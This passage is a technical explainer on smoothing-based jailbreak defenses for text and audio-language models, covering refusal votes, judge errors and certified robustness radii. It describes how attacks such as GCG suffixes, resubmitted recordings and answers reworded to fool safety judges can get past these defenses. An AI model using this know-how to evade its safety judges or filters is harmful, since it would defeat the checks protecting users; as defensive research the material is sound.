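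Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which the vote does not provide, so they optimized the prompts against an approximation of SmoothLLM that changes tokens instead of characters. These prompts did no better than ordinary GCG prompts. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only one, indirect attack. In the preprint, the researchers wrote that SmoothLLM "sets the state-of-the-art", but in the journal version (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025) they claim only "improved robustness". They also derived a guarantee that depends on an assumption about how easily random changes break the attack.

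The character changes made the models less useful. On PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama-2 scored 76.7 percent without the defense. When SmoothLLM replaced a run of characters making up 5 percent of the prompt, the score fell to 58 percent with two copies of the prompt and 70.3 percent with 20.

### The same vote on noised recordings

For a spoken request, Gaussian noise on the waveform takes the place of the changed characters. Noise of this kind is an old idea for simpler systems: *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* mentions a white-noise defense for audio classifiers from 2019. Given a recording x, a noise level σ and a number of copies N, the refusal vote works like this:

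1. Make N noised copies of x, drawing fresh noise with standard deviation σ for each.
2. Run the audio-language model once on each noised copy, with fresh randomness in its choice of tokens, and collect the N answers as text.
3. Apply the judge to each answer separately, setting Jᵢ = 1 if it labels answer i harmful and Jᵢ = 0 if not.
4. Calculate the harmful share h = (J₁ + … + J_N)/N. The vote V is 1 if h > γ and 0 otherwise.
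5. Return an answer that agrees with V.

A model such as Qwen3.5-Omni writes its answer as text before speaking it, so the judge can read all N answers and the assistant only has to speak the one it returns.

The returned answer responds to a noisy recording, in which the model may have misheard a word. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the corresponding problem in text. Its judge sorts answers into acceptances and refusals. If acceptances win the vote, the system answers the original prompt. Otherwise, it returns one of the model's refusals at random.

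Answering the original recording after the vote is better for ordinary users, but it can fail under attack. Suppose the noise partly disrupts an adversarial recording, so that seven of eleven copies get a vague but harmless answer and the other four get a refusal. A judge that recognizes only refusals counts seven acceptances. The system then answers the original recording, in which the attacker's signal is intact, and may give a harmful answer that none of the copies produced. Returning one of the answers already given to the noised copies avoids this.

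### Refused and harmless are different labels

The judge can classify each answer by whether it is harmful or by whether it is a refusal, and the vote serves a different purpose in each case. Refusals are normally harmless, but so are other answers, such as a weather forecast or "I didn't catch that."

If the judge recognizes harm, SmoothLLM's last step makes little sense for a deployed assistant. When most answers are harmful, it returns one of them, even though the system has already identified them as harmful and could give a fixed refusal instead. With that change, no answer that the judge labels harmful would reach the user, whatever the vote. The judge would then provide most of the protection by filtering the output.

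A judge that recognizes only refusals cannot tell a harmful answer from a harmless one, such as a weather forecast. The system has to return answers that are not refusals, or it would never answer anything. It therefore relies on the vote to decide whether a harmful answer gets through. The vote tests whether the safety-trained model tends to refuse the request when noise has disturbed any hidden signal.

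The choice of judge also affects harmless requests. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 3 percent of the noised copies of a harmless request. A harm judge labels both the useful answers and the false refusals as harmless, so picking one at random still returns a refusal 3 percent of the time. With a refusal judge, the useful answers win the vote almost every time, which excludes the false refusals.

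### Three kinds of judge

To see how judges go wrong, suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbor's car and four noised copies get these answers:

- a refusal: "I can't help with that."
- an evasive answer: a short history of car locks
- an answer to garbled speech: "I didn't catch that."
- a half-compliant answer: "I'm sorry you're locked out," followed by the name of a suitable tool but not how to use it

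The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases and labels every answer without one as harmful. For GCG attacks on open models, Robey and colleagues used a list of 13 phrases, including "Sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". This judge would mislabel all four answers. It would label the refusal as harmful because "I can't" is not on the list, and would do the same with the evasive answer and "I didn't catch that." It would label the half-compliant answer as harmless because that answer contains "sorry". Robey and colleagues' longer list for commercial models includes "creativity" and "self-care", so ordinary advice on either subject would count as a refusal.

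Garbled input caused this kind of error in the SmoothLLM experiments. When Robey and colleagues changed 20 percent of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and the judge recorded a jailbreak. With few copies, more noise therefore sometimes appeared to make the attack more successful. An audio version would have the same problem once the noise drowned out the speech. The judge could even label "Sorry, I didn't catch that" a refusal and "I didn't catch that" a jailbreak, because only the first contains a phrase on the list.

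Phrase matching often disagrees with human labels. It agreed with people on 56 percent of 200 examples in *JailbreakBench* (2024) and on 62 percent of 100 examples in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). In the second comparison, it labeled 53.2 percent of the harmless answers harmful and missed 13.2 percent of the harmful ones. GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, also missed 13.2 percent of the harmful answers but labeled only 4.8 percent of the harmless ones harmful. *PandaGuard* (2025) likewise found that phrase matching reported much higher attack success rates than language-model judges did and agreed with them little more often than chance.

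A safety classifier such as Llama Guard is trained to tell safe text from unsafe. It should label the history of car locks and "I didn't catch that" as safe, although the subject of car theft might cause a false alarm. It could label the half-compliant answer either way, depending on how its training examples were labeled. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, shows that classifiers can disagree, with two recent ones differing by about 30 percent in the attack success rates they gave for the same two models.

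A harm judge of this kind would rate a defense as perfect even if the noise were so loud that the assistant understood nothing, because every answer would be harmless. An operator would notice the problem only by testing ordinary requests as well.

The remaining option is to prompt a general language model to label answers from written instructions. The operator can then define evasive and partial answers explicitly, but the labels depend heavily on those definitions. For example, if the model rates harm from 1 to 10 and the operator counts only a 10 as harmful, a half-compliant answer rated 6 is labeled harmless.

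The labels also depend on which model assigns them. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models label the same 900 answers from Gemma-3-12B to jailbreak prompts as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Claude Opus 5 labeled 179 answers as compliance, and Llama-3.1-8B labeled none that way. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference, found 128 compliant answers, of which Llama labeled 96 as evasion and 32 as refusal. Llama still agreed with the reference on 78 percent of the 900 answers, because most were plain refusals that any judge would recognize.

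Bin Safi suggests that small models classify answers by their style. Many jailbreaks ask for harmful content as a story or historical account, and the instructions listed such framing as a sign of evasion. This explanation is consistent with the errors, but Bin Safi did not test it by changing the instructions, and did not try specialized safety classifiers or a judge with only two labels.

Such a judge would disable the defense in a refusal vote that counts only compliance as harmful. It would label every answer 0, and the system would return one of them at random. If 60 percent of the answers were in fact harmful, the user would get a harmful answer 60 percent of the time. Counting every answer that is not a refusal as harmful makes the vote depend less on the judge. The eight models' estimates of the harmful share then range from 20 to 38 percent, compared with 0 to 19.9 percent when only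 compliance counts.

Even that boundary is unclear for some answers. A model asked how to steal card data may explain how to protect it. When Bin Safi decided to count such answers as evasion instead of refusal, the share of answers from another model, Qwen2.5-7B, that one judge labeled as non-refusals rose by 8.9 percentage points. The eight judges each labeled between 49 and 100 of Qwen's answers to 100 encoded requests, many of them garbled, as non-refusals. Human labelers agreed with fewer than half of the evasive labels in the reference.

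These differences make it hard to compare published defenses. In their main experiments, Robey and colleagues used phrase matching for GCG, Llama Guard for PAIR and GPT-4 for two other attacks, so the results for different attacks do not measure quite the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on such mismatched comparisons.

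### What eleven copies can do

Suppose the judge is fixed, and let p be the per-copy rate, the probability that it labels the answer to one noised copy harmful. With eleven copies and γ = 1/2, a harmful answer wins if at least six copies get the harmful label. The probability of this is

P(V = 1) = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of eleven. The results are:

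| Per-copy rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful majority | 0.03% | 1.2% | 7.8% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 98.8% |

The vote reduces a per-copy rate of 20 percent to about 1.2 percent, but raises a rate of 60 percent to about 75 percent. More copies strengthen both effects, and with 21 the results are 0.1 percent and 83 percent. Voting therefore helps only when the per-copy rate is below one half, and it makes an attack more reliable if the attack survives the noise more than half the time. This may explain the increase that Pratap and colleagues saw, as may a judge that mistakes confused answers for compliance.

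Lin and colleagues give a general condition for the vote to succeed. For it to refuse with a probability of at least 1 − ε, it is enough that the chance of a refusal on a single copy be at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

With eleven copies and ε = 0.01, the general condition requires the assistant to refuse nearly 96 percent of copies, so the per-copy rate of non-refusal can be at most about 0.04. The exact binomial sum allows a rate of about 0.19, so the general condition is much stricter than necessary for small numbers of copies.

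A chance of 1.2 percent per request is not the end of the matter, because an attacker can submit the same recording again and the assistant will draw fresh noise. Over 100 submissions of the request with p = 0.2, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 0.01165)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.69.

The vote still slows the attack. The first success takes 86 submissions on average, compared with five if the assistant answers a single noised copy. With 21 copies, the chance of at least one success in 100 submissions falls to about 9 percent. Reusing the same noise for identical recordings would help little, because the attacker could make an inaudible edit to get new noise. Limiting the number of attempts would help more.

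Resubmitting an unchanged recording only gives the attacker more chances to win the vote by luck. Changing the wording or the voice can also produce a version whose per-copy success rate is above one half, and the vote would then favor the attacker every time that version is submitted.

### Choosing the threshold

An operator can block more attacks by requiring fewer refusals to reject a request. In the extreme case, one refusal among ten copies is enough. A harmful answer then gets through only if all ten copies comply. Even if each copy complies with a probability of 0.6, the probability that all ten do is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 percent.

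Refusing a request whenever the model refuses any of its noised copies blocks more harmless requests from ordinary users. If the model wrongly refuses 3 percent of the noised copies of a harmless request, the chance of at least one refusal among ten copies is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 percent. The table compares three thresholds, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes and that every answer to the harmful request is either a refusal or harmful.

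| Refusals needed among ten copies | Harmful answer at p = 0.2 | Harmful answer at p = 0.6 | False refusal at 3% per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.001% | 0.6% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.008% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 5 (γ = 1/2) | 0.6% | 63% | under 0.001% |

Requiring three refusals looks like a good compromise in this example, but that depends on how often the model refuses harmless requests. Audio-language models can refuse much more than 3 percent of them. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models on 100 harmless spoken requests and measured an average refusal rate of 17.1 percent with no defense. Instructing the models to be careful raised the average to 46.1 percent.

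Robey and colleagues tried the rule under which one refusal is enough, setting γ = (N − 1)/N. In some cases their variant answers the original prompt, so that ordinary users get an answer free of typing errors. As printed, it does this when the vote is 0, meaning that at least one copy led to a refusal. That would give the attacker the jailbroken answer in most of the cases the defense is supposed to stop, and it does not fit the low attack success rates they report. They presumably meant to answer the original prompt only if no copy leads to a refusal. With this variant, the models followed instructions as well as they did without a defense.

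Requiring all ten copies to comply lowered PAIR's attack success rate on Vicuna only from 47 to 43 percent. If every PAIR prompt had the same chance of succeeding on each copy, a chance of about 0.54 would explain the 47 percent, and the stricter threshold should have cut the success rate to about 0.2 percent. The prompts probably had different chances, and most of those that got through probably did so on nearly every copy. Mistakes by the judge may also have contributed.

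### Why an average rate does not fit the formula

The binomial formula requires the copies to be independent. For a given recording they are, because each copy gets its own noise and its own random choice of tokens. Every copy also has the same probability p of a harmful label, so the labels behave like eleven flips of one biased coin. Given p, a harmful first answer does not make a harmful second answer any more likely.

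Different requests, however, are like coins with different biases. The model may refuse one request on every copy and comply with another on most of them. Researchers usually report the average over a whole test set, and that average can't stand in for p. An average per-copy rate of 0.2 is compatible with very different outcomes after a vote among eleven copies:

- If every request has a rate of 0.2, the vote lowers the attack success rate to 1.2 percent.
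- If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the vote leaves it at 20 percent.
- If a third of the requests have a rate of 0.6 and the rest have a rate of zero, the vote raises it to 25 percent.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, studied this effect for multiple-choice questions that a language model answers several times. More votes improved results on questions the model usually got right and worsened them on the others. On a test set containing both kinds, accuracy could rise and then fall as the number of votes increased. They calculated performance on the whole set by working out the result of the vote on each question and then averaging across questions, which is also the right order for refusals.

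Measurements suggest that refusal rates do vary this much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) repeated harmful prompts with different random seeds. The models consistently refused most of the prompts, but refused a smaller group on only some runs. At a common sampling setting, between 12 and 24 percent of prompts changed outcome from one seed to another, depending on the model.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the success rate of attacks on commercial models varied widely across 159 harmful prompts. For a prompt with probability p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts was 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as independence implies. The average over all prompts rose much more slowly with k, because some prompts had such a small p that they usually needed a very large number of attempts to succeed.

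Spoken requests show a similar gap. Feng and colleagues altered each harmful recording in 20 random ways, such as changing its speed or pitch or adding noise, and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. The success rate rose from 7.1 percent for a single plain recording to 22.3 percent. If every attempt had an independent 7.1 percent chance of success, whatever the request or model, at least one of 20 would succeed 77 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the alterations may change the rate, but a difference this large suggests that the models refuse many of the requests almost every time.

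How often the vote refuses harmless requests depends on how refusals are spread across them. Feng and colleagues measured a false refusal rate of 17.1 percent, which we assume noise leaves unchanged. If every harmless request had that chance of refusal on each copy, a rule that refuses after one refusal among ten copies would turn away 85 percent of harmless requests. If the models always refused the same 17.1 percent of requests and never the others, the rule would still refuse only 17.1 percent. The true figure lies in between, and finding it requires running the complete vote on each request.

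## What is guaranteed once a judge turns answers into labels

A refusal vote replaces free-form answers with labels, which the certificate of Cohen and colleagues requires. Seferis and colleagues use this step to extend the certificate to models that answer in text. They worked with images, but the argument does not depend on the kind of input, so it also applies to sound.

### The argument

For a spoken request, it has four premises:

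1. The base model turns each noised copy into a text, which may differ from run to run.
2. A judge gives each text exactly one label from a fixed list.
3. The model followed by the judge is therefore a function from recordings to labels, possibly a random one.
4. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any such function, whatever happens inside it.

No perturbation smaller than the certified radius can change the most probable label. If the judge labels 990 of 1,000 answers as refusals, the radius is about 1.98σ, the same as for a classifier that labels the recordings directly.

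The argument is valid as long as the judge doesn't use the original recording. It can use the answer and the noised copy that led to it. An operator might want to give the judge a transcript of the original to clarify what a short answer such as "Yes, both at once" refers to. But an attacker who altered the recording could then alter the transcript too, and the judge would apply one rule to the clean recording and another to the attacked one. The proof would no longer apply, because it compares a single fixed rule under two noise distributions. For the same reason, a certificate stops being valid when the operator updates the model or the judge.

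The guarantee also concerns the probability of a label, and a vote among a few copies can come out differently. Suppose the assistant refuses 98 percent of the noised copies of a clean recording, which gives a radius of 2.05σ. A perturbation of length 1.53σ is well inside that radius, but it could lower the refusal rate to 70 percent. Refusal would still be the most probable label, as certified. But if all the other answers were harmful, a vote among eleven copies would produce a harmful majority about 8 percent of the time, and that figure could approach 50 percent near the edge of the radius.

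The certificate can also accommodate a stricter rule than a simple majority. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the radius within which the probability of a label stays above any threshold τ:

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

A low refusal threshold makes it easier to certify that a safety filter will keep labeling an input unsafe. If an assistant refuses whenever the probability of refusal is above 0.2, a request refused on 90 percent of copies is guaranteed to be refused within a radius of 2.12σ, compared with 1.28σ under majority voting. But the lower threshold gives harmless requests less protection. If the model wrongly refuses 3 percent of the copies of a harmless request, the radius within which an answer is guaranteed falls from 1.88σ to 1.04σ. This would make it easier for an attacker to make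 the assistant useless by causing it to refuse harmless requests.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same combination of model and judge for text prompts, but warns that practical certificates may remain hard to obtain this way. Its experiments certify a detector applied to the prompt instead of a judge applied to the answer. The equivalent for speech would be a classifier that labels each noised recording as a harmful or harmless request. This would take less computation, since the assistant wouldn't have to answer every copy, but the certificate would not cover the assistant's eventual answer.

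### Three kinds of label

Seferis and colleagues describe three ways to obtain labels. The first is the harmful-or-harmless judgment from the refusal vote. Its main drawback, they acknowledge, is that the smoothed system produces a verdict rather than an answer, so the operator has to decide separately which answer to give the user.

The second applies to models that control a robot through a limited set of commands, such as the Stretch 3, a service robot whose actions include moving its base forward, opening its gripper and raising its arm. Each action is a label, and a simple rule can correct typos in the model's output. Here the label is the output, so the certificate covers what the robot will do. A voice assistant that only switches lights or locks doors could have the same kind of guarantee. The list of labels grows quickly once commands include details, because "set a timer for ten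 minutes" and "set a timer for twelve minutes" need different labels.

The third, for general questions, treats answers with the same meaning as one class. The procedure builds its list of classes as it goes:

1. Store the answer to the first noised copy with a count of one.
2. For each new answer, ask the judge whether it means the same as an answer already stored.
3. If it does, add one to that answer's count. If not, store the new answer with a count of one.
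4. Return the stored answer with the highest count.

Having a judge label answers by meaning fixes the weakness of voting on exact wording, so ten differently worded refusals can count as ten votes for the same class. With a perfect judge, the vote is valid even if nobody has listed the classes in advance, because sameness of meaning would divide all possible texts into fixed groups, and the procedure would only show which groups occur.

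Real judges do not always sort texts into consistent groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which groups answers by meaning to measure how unsure a model is, notes that a language model may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The groups can then depend on the order in which the answers arrive. This caused no noticeable problem in the paper's experiments, but an attacker would look for cases where the order matters.

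The order in which answers arrive can change the result of the vote. Suppose eleven noised copies of a harmful request get five matching compliant answers, two curt refusals, two refusals with a little safety advice, and two answers that are mostly safety advice. The judge matches the refusals with a little advice to both other kinds of non-compliant answer, but it does not match curt refusals to answers that are mostly advice. If a refusal with a little advice arrives before the other non-compliant answers, all six form one group and win by six to five. If a curt refusal arrives first, the largest non-compliant group has at most four members, and the compliant answer wins.

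False matches also become more likely as the number of stored answers grows. If the judge wrongly matches two different answers 2 percent of the time and its errors are independent, comparing a new answer with 30 stored ones gives about a 45 percent chance of at least one false match. Seferis and colleagues prove their results for only two kinds of answer and call the extension to more kinds straightforward. If answers are grouped by meaning, that extension would have to account for errors that accumulate with each comparison.

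### The experiment on harmful prompts

Seferis and colleagues tested the harmful-or-harmless version on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes an image and a text prompt. They used a published set of 40 harmful prompts, including requests for bank robbery instructions and for a post explaining that the Earth is flat. They paired each prompt with an image because the attack they wanted to guard against alters the image until the model complies with the prompt. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, left the text unchanged, and had another language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, label each answer as harmful or harmless. They set the error rate α to 0.001 and used up to 10,000 noised copies.

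Most prompts received a certificate for the label "harmless", and the average radius was similar to those of earlier image classifiers. Of the four prompts the paper shows individually, one could not be certified because LLaVA gave mostly harmful answers. Llama 3.2, a model with stronger safety training, gave harmless answers more consistently. The experiment also worked with other noise levels and with images that matched the topics of the prompts. The paper reports certified radii and the share of prompts certified at each radius, but not attack success rates against the smoothed model.

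The experiment's refusal rates and radii do not carry over to a voice assistant. LLaVA received the harmful request as clean text, and the image could be irrelevant to it, so the model could recognize and refuse the request however noisy the image was. In a spoken request, the noise is added to the signal that carries the words, and loud noise can hide the content that the model should refuse.

Gemma judged each answer without the user's request. That keeps the argument sound but makes some answers impossible to judge. "Yes, that amount is enough" is harmless if the user asked about flour but harmful if they asked about poison. Spoken answers are often short, so a voice assistant would probably have this problem more often than a model writing bank-robbery instructions. Seferis and colleagues chose Gemma as a compromise between accuracy and efficiency, and do not report its error rate on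 these answers.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The certificate for the judge's majority label holds however inaccurate the judge is. Seferis and colleagues also want a certificate for the true label, the one a perfect judge would give. This is possible in principle because the true label is also a function of the noised recording, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to it. To get this certificate, the operator needs a lower bound on the true share of harmless answers, calculated from the judge's labels alone.

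Let p be the true probability that the answer to a noised copy is harmless, q the probability that the judge labels it harmless, and e the judge's error rate. A harmless label can come from a harmless answer that the judge gets right or a harmful one that it gets wrong:

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

Solving for p gives their Theorem 4.1:

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

In practice, the operator puts the lower confidence bound for q into the formula. With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is about 0.944. The corrected share p is higher than the judged share q because most answers are harmless, so a judge with the same error rate on harmless and harmful answers wrongly flags more answers than it wrongly clears.

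Theorem 4.2 covers the case where the operator knows only that e is below one half. If q is above one half, the right-hand side of the formula increases with e, so its lowest value is q, at e = 0. The operator can therefore use the judged share as a lower bound for the true share without knowing the error rate. This would be very useful, since almost any judge is right more than half the time.

The paper's abstract requires only a bound on the judge's error rate e, but Theorem 4.1 needs the exact rate. Suppose q = 0.9 and the operator knows only that the judge is wrong at most 10 percent of the time. Inserting e = 0.1 gives p = 0.8/0.8 = 1 and an infinite radius. If the judge in fact makes no mistakes, p is 0.9 and the radius is 1.28σ. Inserting an upper bound on e therefore gives a radius that is too large, and the radius grows as the assumed error rate rises. Only a lower bound on e is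 safe to insert. Zero is always a lower bound, and inserting it gives Theorem 4.2.

The second problem affects both theorems. The proof replaces the probability that the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one with its overall error rate, which is correct only if the judge makes both kinds of mistakes equally often. Let b be the share of harmful answers that it misses and a the share of harmless answers that it flags. The general formula is

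p = (q − b)/(1 − a − b).

Suppose a judge misses 10 percent of harmful answers and makes no other mistakes. If it labels 60 percent of the answers harmless, the true harmless share is 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent. The judged share q is therefore not a lower bound on the true share, which contradicts Theorem 4.2. The radius calculated from q is 0.25σ, but the true share supports only 0.14σ. If the same judge labeled 54 percent of the answers harmless, the true share would be below 49 percent, and the certificate would give the wrong majority label.

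The conclusion of Theorem 4.2 still holds for the label "harmless" if the judge misses harmful answers no more often than it flags harmless ones, and the two rates add up to less than one. Whether a judge meets this condition has to be measured. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety judges on 100 answers that people had labeled, half of them harmful. They then had a language model retell the answers as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that the correct labels had not changed. The first two columns below show their measurements on the original answers. The last two apply the judges' error rates to a hypothetical request for which only 40 percent of the answers are truly harmless, so a correct vote would find a harmful majority.

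| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Judged harmless, original style | Judged harmless, retold as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 38% | 56% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 66% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 38% | 34% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 36% | 45% |

Even if nine in ten answers were harmful, ShieldGemma would label 54 percent of all the answers harmless, and 10,000 noised copies would be enough to certify harmless as the majority label. The HarmBench classifier gets the majority right when answers are in their original style, but wrong when the same content is told as a story. The individual rates are rough because there were only 50 answers of each kind, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

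Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for the judge's errors with a 1978 formula for imperfect tests, which is equivalent to the general one above. They estimate the judge's two error rates from answers that people have labeled. In one example, where the judge accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones, it takes about 200 labeled answers to narrow the confidence interval to a width of 0.1. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, account for the uncertainty in such estimates when testing whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Their test controls the chance of approving an unsafe model, but it recognizes safe models noticeably less often than it would if the judge's error rates were known exactly.

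A cautious operator can use a simpler bound. If the judge catches at least a share c of harmful answers, the true harmful share is at most the flagged share divided by c. False alarms only add to the flagged share, so ignoring them is safe. Suppose the judge labels all 1,000 answers harmless, so the upper bound on the flagged share is 0.69 percent. Suppose it also caught all 50 harmful answers in a separate check, so we can be 99.9 percent confident that it catches at least 87 percent of them. The true harmful share is then at most 0.79 percent, and the radius falls from 2.46σ to 2.41σ. The correction reduces the radius only slightly when the vote is nearly unanimous.

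The value of c has to hold for the answers to this particular request, not just on average. A judge that catches 98 percent of harmful answers overall may still miss almost all answers of one kind, as Llama-3.1-8B did with compliant answers in Bin Safi's comparison. If a request produces the kind of answer the judge misses, the judge can label all 1,000 harmful answers harmless, and the vote will look as safe as possible. The operator also can't easily measure c for a single request, because a model that nearly always refuses it produces hardly any harmful answers to check.

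*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this variation is large. In its audit of 6,642 human-labeled answers from four models under several attacks, the judges' accuracy was close to chance and varied with the attack, the model and the subject. On plainly worded harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45 percent of the time for one model's answers and 58 percent for another's. These figures exaggerate the problem for a refusal vote, because people labeled only answers that a first judge had already called harmful, which left out plain refusals, the most common answers and the easiest to judge. Adding more judges may not help much, because for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

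### A certified label is not a certified answer

Even with a perfect judge, the certificate does not guarantee that the answer is accurate or useful, or that its wording stays the same. Suppose a traveler asks which platform the train to Leeds leaves from, and the assistant answers "platform 4" on every noised copy. An attacker then adds a faint signal that changes the answer to "platform 9" on every copy. The judge labels both answers harmless, so the majority label is unchanged and the certificate is correct, but the traveler misses the train. Center smoothing, the method of Kumar and Goldstein, limits how far the answer itself can move, but the two answers are so close in wording that the limit may still allow the change.

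An assistant can become less useful as its certified radius grows. As long as the votes are unanimous, doubling the noise level σ doubles the radius. If the noise is so loud that the assistant can't make out any request, all its answers are labeled "harmless" and the vote is unanimous. An operator who chose σ to maximize the radius would end up with such an assistant.

Refusal is the exception, because differences in wording between refusals do not matter. If the judge detects refusals and the assistant replies with one fixed sentence whenever refusals win the vote, a certified refusal label determines the exact wording of the answer. Seferis and colleagues regard this as the most important case, in which the system refuses a harmful request and should keep refusing it under any small perturbation. When refusals lose the vote, the certificate does not limit what the answer contains.

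The system that the operator certifies also includes the judge and any weakness in it that an attacker can exploit. Eiras and colleagues modified harmful answers to make a judge more likely to miss the harmful content, without removing that content. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on unmodified answers, missed all of the modified ones in the worst case. The researchers made these changes directly and did not try to induce them through the model's input, but they consider an attack that does so feasible for at least some models. If such an attack on an assistant succeeded within the certified radius, the judge would still label most answers harmless, as the certificate guarantees, while the user received harmful ones.

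If an operator has a good estimate of the judge's mistakes on the clean recording, the certificate for the true label also covers the attacked recording. It limits how often the model can produce truly harmful answers there, even if the attack confuses the judge. Trying to correct for the judge's errors is therefore worthwhile, despite the problems with the two theorems.

### A harmful request that the model already answers

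Suppose safety training failed to cover a harmful request, and the assistant gives harmful answers to 990 of 1,000 noised copies of it, with no hidden signal in the audio. If the judge labels every answer correctly, the procedure returns the label "harmful" with a radius of 1.98σ. This certificate is as valid as any other. The prompt that Seferis and colleagues could not certify is a case of this kind. They counted it as a failure because they took "harmless" as the correct label for every prompt, but a clear majority of harmful answers would have supported a certificate for "harmful".

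The certificate's usefulness depends on how the assistant uses the vote. When most answers are labeled harmful, SmoothLLM's original rule would have the assistant return one of them, and the certificate would guarantee that harmful answers remain the majority when the recording changes slightly. If the assistant instead gives a fixed refusal, the same certificate becomes useful, because an attacker can't disguise the request with a small perturbation. With a judge that recognizes only refusals, the assistant would answer the request because it couldn't identify the harmful majority.

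Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a certificate also doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input, because an adversarial input can have its own certificate. In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), an altered photograph that a smoothed classifier mislabeled received a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. A large radius is therefore not evidence that a recording is clean. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access.

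### A new recording with no clean original

The certificate compares a clean recording with a perturbed one. If an attacker phrases a harmful request in a new way, records it and sends it to the assistant, the recording contains no added signal and there is no clean original to measure its distance from. The certificate guarantees only that when the assistant refuses a recording, it also refuses others close to it. Earlier refusals of the same request in other words or another voice don't help, because those recordings are too far away.

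The operator can still draw a limited conclusion from a certificate computed on the recording that arrives. If the most probable label is "not a refusal", with a radius of 1.98σ, then no recording within that distance has refusal as its most probable label. If the attacker started from a refused recording, the perturbation must have been at least 1.98σ long. The certificate therefore rules out a faint optimized signal on top of a refused request, provided σ is large enough for the radius to cover such signals. It does not rule out a louder signal, a new phrasing or a request the model was always willing to answer.

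The guarantee fits best when the attacker is someone other than the speaker. If a hidden sound in a video or room interferes with a user's request, the user's speech is the clean original, and the certificate limits what a sufficiently quiet sound can do to the label. The guarantee also fits the laboratory attacks described earlier, which start with a spoken question that the model refuses and add an optimized perturbation.

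Many assistants accept typed text or images alongside speech, so an attacker can change a second input. Seferis and colleagues hold the text fixed, so their certificate for the image does not cover an attacker who also edits the prompt. Delattre and colleagues show that certifying each input separately does not solve this. A picture and a sentence can each be harmless alone but harmful together, and changes within each input's certified limit can jointly change the label. For example, if a recording and an image have the same noise level σ and the radius for the pair is R, a perturbation of 0.9R in each has a combined length of 1.27R, which is outside the guarantee.

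Text has no such simple distance, because it changes in whole tokens. Delattre and colleagues add both random changes to the text and Gaussian noise to the image, then find the worst possible classifier for the two together. This gives a radius for the image that depends on how many tokens the attacker may change, and can only shrink as that number grows. They certify a filter that reads the text and the image, not a judge that reads an answer, and their experiments do not include sound. The proof would also work for a recording in place of the image, since it requires only Gaussian noise on a list of numbers.

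## Guarantees that assume the attack is fragile

A certified radius covers perturbations only up to a certain size, and many real attacks are larger. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* certifies a text safety detector that votes on prompts with randomly changed characters, much as SmoothLLM does. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, the guarantee covered, on average, 3.16 changed characters anywhere in the prompt or an added suffix of 5.26 characters. The GCG suffixes that Robey and colleagues used against Llama-2 averaged 95 characters. Better methods could not raise the first figure much, because the paper puts its ceiling at about four characters, which is enough to turn a question about making a bomb into one about making a cake.

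Robey and colleagues assumed that the attack stops working when its characters change, rather than limiting its length. Their guarantee therefore covers long suffixes, but only those for which the assumption is true.

### A suffix that fails after k changes

Suppose a prompt of m characters consists of a harmful request and an adversarial suffix of m_S characters that makes the model comply. Robey and colleagues call the suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever k or more of its characters are changed and works whenever fewer are. They introduced k-instability as a simplifying assumption to help choose the number of copies and the amount of noise. They based it on their finding that changing 10 percent of the characters in GCG suffixes could reduce the attack success rate to below 1 percent.

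The probability that SmoothLLM stops such an attack follows in three steps:

1. SmoothLLM picks M positions at random in the whole prompt, where M is the share q times m, rounded down. The chance that exactly i of them fall in the suffix is C(m_S, i) C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).
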